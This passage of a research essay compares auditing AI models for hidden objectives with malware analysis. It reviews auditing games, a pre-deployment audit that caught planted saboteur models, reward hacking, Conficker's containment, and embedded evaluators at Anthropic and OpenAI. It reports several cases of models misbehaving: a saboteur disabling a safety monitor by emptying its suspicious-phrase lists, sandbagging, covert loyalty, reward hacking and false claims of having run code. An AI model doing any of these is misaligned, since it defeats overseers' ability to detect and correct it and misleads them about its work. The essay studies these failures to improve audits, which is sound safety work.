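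Some apparent successes may also have little to do with reading a model's internals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues point out in *Pando* that a white-box tool can seem useful just because it leads the auditor to try better prompts. Their benchmark therefore gives every method the same prompts. Gradient-based methods still beat the black-box ones, so the models' internals did contain some useful information.

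Three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games gave no advantage in a test on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models, such as a coding error that a model made because the names of a function's parameters misled it. The researchers edited the prompts, ran the model again and recorded whether the behaviour changed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the result of each edit. Its predictions were no better with access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

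The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. The output almost never stated that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that these behaviours were simpler than those in serious safety audits, where the tools might do better, but they still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

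This evidence suggests that an auditor with limited time should start with a wide variety of prompts and, if possible, compare the suspect model with its base model. White-box tools are worth adding when prompting stops producing results, mainly as a source of ideas to test. Some of them, such as natural language autoencoders, take a lot of compute.

### Three saboteurs, two ordinary models and one auditor

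AuditBench's agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, but a company about to release a model doesn't know whether that model has one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's release audit on five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic.

To make the saboteurs, the researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded what it did on real internal tasks. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained the saboteurs on what remained. For one saboteur, they added invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically. The two benign models also came from Sonnet 4.5.

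Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a user asked a model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so the monitor could no longer detect deception.

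The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged the sabotage in nearly all the relevant transcripts, but the evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models, so the average scores of the other two sabotaging models didn't stand out. An overall score can be reassuring even when one of the transcripts contains a confession. The human found both models by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which is ordinary triage.

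The researchers had not tried to teach these models to hide. Auditing went much worse with a set of subtler models. The UK AISI ran a game with two models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on certain tasks, and three harmless decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly. Shenoy and colleagues later got a faint signal by applying their adapter to the two sandbagging models, which then described sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. That difference would be a reason to examine a model more closely, but not enough to conclude that it is sandbagging.

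Disloyalty that shows only in narrow circumstances is also difficult to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models trained to secretly favour one particular person in such circumstances. Black-box audits mostly failed when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, and didn't do very well even when the auditor did. Catching an overt saboteur therefore gives little assurance that an audit would catch a model whose disloyalty rarely shows.

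### Objectives without an author

Someone chose every objective planted in these games, so an auditor could try to guess that person's aims, as malware analysts do. An ordinary model's objectives may not have an author whose aims an auditor could guess.

A model can acquire an objective because training happens to reward it. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that fools the tests. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic study in which reward hacking during training led to misbehaviour well beyond the original cheating. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. This looks much like a backdoor triggered by agentic work, although nobody chose the trigger or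 the payload.

The same study found that the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. What a model learns from cheating seems to depend partly on whether its instructions present cheating as forbidden, which an auditor would miss by examining only the rewards.

If nobody planted a model's objective, an auditor loses some of their best evidence. There may be no poisoned documents to find, and Anthropic warns that a model's misalignment might not be traceable to any particular data. The auditor can still use a buyer's brief to show that nobody asked for a behaviour, but this no longer suggests that somebody is hiding something.

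A correct answer is also harder to define when no one has planted the objective. In the 2025 game, Anthropic could confirm that the objective was to please reward models, because Anthropic had planted it. If the same habits had emerged on their own, an auditor might have called them one objective, several objectives or a collection of unrelated quirks, with no known answer to check against.

The auditor could still test whether the explanation predicts anything new. If a model is trying to please reward models, it should also exploit a bias that nobody trained it to exploit. There would be no reason to expect this from a model that had only learned 52 separate habits. The public copy of the 2025 model passes this kind of test, which *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* takes as evidence that the model has internalised its objective.

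### Are planted behaviours fair stand-ins?

The advantage of planted behaviours is that somebody knows the right answer. Some are also realistic. For example, exploiting reward models is a known problem in leading AI systems and contributes to their tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Planted objectives may be too easy to find, however. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while an objective that develops over long and varied training might be spread more widely. Kocher and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. An earlier activation-based method got worse as the share of ordinary text grew. Their own method still outperformed it even with twice as much ordinary text as relevant text, but a real training run could dilute the evidence far more.

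In other ways, the games may be too hard. The AuditBench team collected its models' confessions and trained the models not to confess again. A model that acquires an objective by accident may never get such training, so it might describe the objective when asked, though it might also be unable to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which covers the UK AISI's game, raises the possibility that real sandbagging models wouldn't think of their sandbagging as deliberate, in which case a tool that looks for signs of deliberate deception could miss them.

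Some planted behaviours may also be weaker than their labels suggest. AuditBench includes a second set of models based on Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new auditing method on seven of them, after filtering the models by how clearly each one showed its hidden behaviour compared with the original Qwen model. An auditor who finds nothing in a model that barely shows its planted behaviour may not have made a mistake.

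The method works on both planted and unplanted behaviours. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but let only a small share of the adapter's weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less training to show it openly. The researchers measure this as

recovered share = score after training some of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

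This distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. The researchers also tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody is known to have planted this behavior, and another team had needed a large search to find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the adapter's weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in the model.

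This is better evidence than another success on planted behaviours, but the method needs examples of the behaviour to start with, so the auditor must already suspect it. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Game organisers could make their models more realistic by copying the way an objective might really arise. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends this and suggests using models that become misaligned through reward hacking. But the organisers wouldn't have chosen the objective, so they would have to work out what it was before they could judge the auditors' answers.

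## Shared samples and outside evaluators

In most auditing games, one agent or team does the whole job, from the first prompt to the final explanation. Malware analysts usually divide the work, often between competing companies. This is possible because any of them can get a copy of the malware. Outsiders can't get the weights of the most capable AI models, so in late 2026 some auditors began working inside the companies that own them.

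### What different malware analysts are trying to find out

Votipka and colleagues watched experts who were each taking one program apart. In *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) asked broader questions, including where analysts get their files and who uses the results. They interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies for about an hour each, and sorted 20 of them by the evidence each analyst collected.

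| What they collect | What they use it for | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, internet addresses and domain names | Blocking malware that somebody has already identified | 1 |
| What the program does to a computer and network | Detecting similar malware, sorting it into families, reporting what it can do | 12 |
| Attackers' methods across several attacks | Understanding an attacker's strategy and preparing defences | 7 |

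The analyst in the first row can stop as soon as he has an address to block. Clients of the analysts in the second row may want to know whether a program records keystrokes or takes screenshots. One analyst in the third row reproduces an attacker's technique on an isolated machine and turns on defences to see which ones stop it. Another passes his findings to a team that looks for links between attacks and sometimes discovers that the same group carried out several of them.

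Teams pass difficult files to other teams. One participant's team received files that were packed or too complicated to analyse by searching their strings. Most participants analysed between five and 20 samples a week, so they tried not to repeat work and gave variants of known malware a low priority. Ten favoured the newest samples. Fifteen usually ran a sample for less than five minutes, but three of those who studied attackers' methods followed some malware for months.

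The study shows that "analysing malware" can mean quite different tasks, most of which don't require a full explanation of the program. It had too few participants to show how common each kind of task is.

### What one analyst can reuse from another

VirusTotal lets analysts reuse files and verdicts. Seven of the 12 analysts in the second row supplemented their clients' samples with others from VirusTotal and similar collections. The fast16 program had been on VirusTotal for years before anyone knew what to look for.

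YARA is a format for sharing signatures. A YARA rule is a short text file that lists patterns and how many of them must be present for a match. For the fake invoice viewer, the analyst could write a rule that matches any program containing "HOW_TO_RESTORE.txt", "FIN-" and the start of the AES table. Many harmless programs contain the table, but all three patterns together would be a good clue. Other companies could then use the rule to search their own files without sending her the files.

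An analyst who knows a sample's family name can look up earlier reports on the same malware. But 14 participants told Yong Wong and colleagues that it is often hard to decide whether a sample belongs to a family. Companies also don't always use the same name for a family. Conficker, a program that spread between Windows computers from 2008, was also known as Downadup and Kido. The name "Conficker C" was ambiguous too, because Microsoft used it for the version that most other researchers called B++.

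ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives analysts common names for what attackers do. It separates *tactics* (attackers' goals) from *techniques* (ways of achieving them). The invoice viewer's encryption would come under "Data Encrypted for Impact", and Gauss's method of making a key from folder names is "Environmental Keying". Two programs can use the same technique without sharing any code, so a company can use one analyst's report to check its defences against malware it has never seen.

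Uploading a sample to a public site can also warn the attackers. Two participants avoided letting malware contact the real internet during an investigation because of a similar risk that its operators would notice.

### How a group of competitors contained Conficker

Conficker infected millions of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month before the malware appeared. Each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. Conficker's author could control these computers by registering just one of the names.

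Once analysts had reverse engineered the calculation, they could produce the same lists in advance and register the names first. The security company FireEye had already tried this against other malware, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control. In early 2009, companies and researchers therefore formed the Conficker Working Group to share the job. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members and describes who did what:

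- SRI International, a research institute, analysed new versions of the malware.
- Microsoft released a removal tool and recruited other organisations.
- The companies that manage endings such as .com, .org and .biz registered or blocked the names.
- ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees and contacted the organisations that manage national endings.
- Georgia Tech stored data about infected computers, because competing companies accepted it as neutral.

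Most of these organisations could act on the list that the reverse engineering produced without understanding Conficker's code. Several members said that a six-month analysis would have come far too late.

The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across 116 endings, and each computer tried 500 of those names. The group had less than three weeks to get help from more than 100 countries, but it blocked every name on the first day. Missing a name on the older list of 250 was potentially more serious, because that one name could reach every computer. If each computer chose its 500 names at random, a missed name from the new list would reach about 1% of them that day.

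The group missed some of the older names in March, mostly through human error. The Rendon Group gives the number as two in one place and three in another. These mistakes let the malware's author upgrade more computers to the new version. The members were volunteers, many with full-time jobs, and had little time to check the lists twice. Nobody could give them orders because, as one member put it, "they'd quit". A few members thought two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the errors.

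The group's growth caused other problems. The main mailing list reached at least 300 people, which made decisions difficult, and some members worried that Conficker's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which helped, but the teams didn't always tell each other what they were doing. Members also argued over who could speak to journalists, and most who commented on the US government said it took information from the group and gave none back.

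All but one of the people interviewed thought the group had succeeded, at least partly, in slowing the malware and preventing a major attack. That is hard to prove, because the malware's author doesn't seem to have tried very hard. At least five million computers were still infected when the review was written, and nobody had identified the author or established what Conficker was for. The group was able to block the malware's instructions without ever learning its purpose.

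### METR's staff at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to do much of their testing on finished AI models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company before anyone else can use it. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

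Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

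Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation and a bank can't normally ask its regulator to leave.

Redactions can make a big difference to what readers learn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, found that Anthropic's progress had sped up considerably. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of that conclusion on trust.

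### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training |
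| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code, training data and copies of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs.

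Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

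Critics thought these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, which could easily discourage employees from reporting problems.

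OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics about Altman's promise, but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let assessors in.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give software companies this time. But a software company has more reason to hurry than a developer that keeps its weights private, because anyone else with a copy of the program might find the flaw in the meantime.

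### Better evidence, but fewer people who can check it

Embedded evaluators can see things that malware analysts rarely can, such as the training data and earlier versions of the model. This access could help a great deal, as access to the training data did in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't repeat the work. SentinelOne, Reversemode and Symantec each added to the explanation of fast16 because all three could examine the same files. If Apollo reports that a model has never tried to undermine OpenAI's controls, a rival evaluator can't get the model and look for a mistake.

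The incentives also differ. An antivirus company earns money by detecting malware, and the malware's author has no say in what the company publishes. An AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to start work and probably hopes to be invited back. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

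### Few real backdoors to study

These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download one, and two auditors can compare findings on it as easily as malware analysts can on a suspicious file. The auditors' main problem is a shortage of models they know to be malicious.

Analysts can collect samples of malware that spreads when it reaches networks they monitor. When Conficker appeared, the number of infected computers trying to get into a network that SRI monitored for attacks rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 in less than a day. A backdoored model doesn't have to spread, and a user who triggers the backdoor may mistake the result for an ordinary error.

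Outside research and demonstrations, publicly confirmed cases of attackers hiding backdoors in a model's weights appear to be very rare. The better-documented attacks through model hubs use ordinary malicious code in file formats such as Pickle. We can't tell from the number of confirmed cases whether attackers seldom bother with weights because a Pickle file is easier, or whether auditors are missing backdoors that exist.

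Researchers therefore mostly study backdoors that they or other researchers planted, including those in the large collections of models that TrojAI has published. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK that gives auditors some common names for attacks on AI systems, including poisoned data and backdoored models. But there doesn't seem to be a public collection of backdoors from real attacks, with the weights, triggers and payloads that another auditor would need to test a detector.
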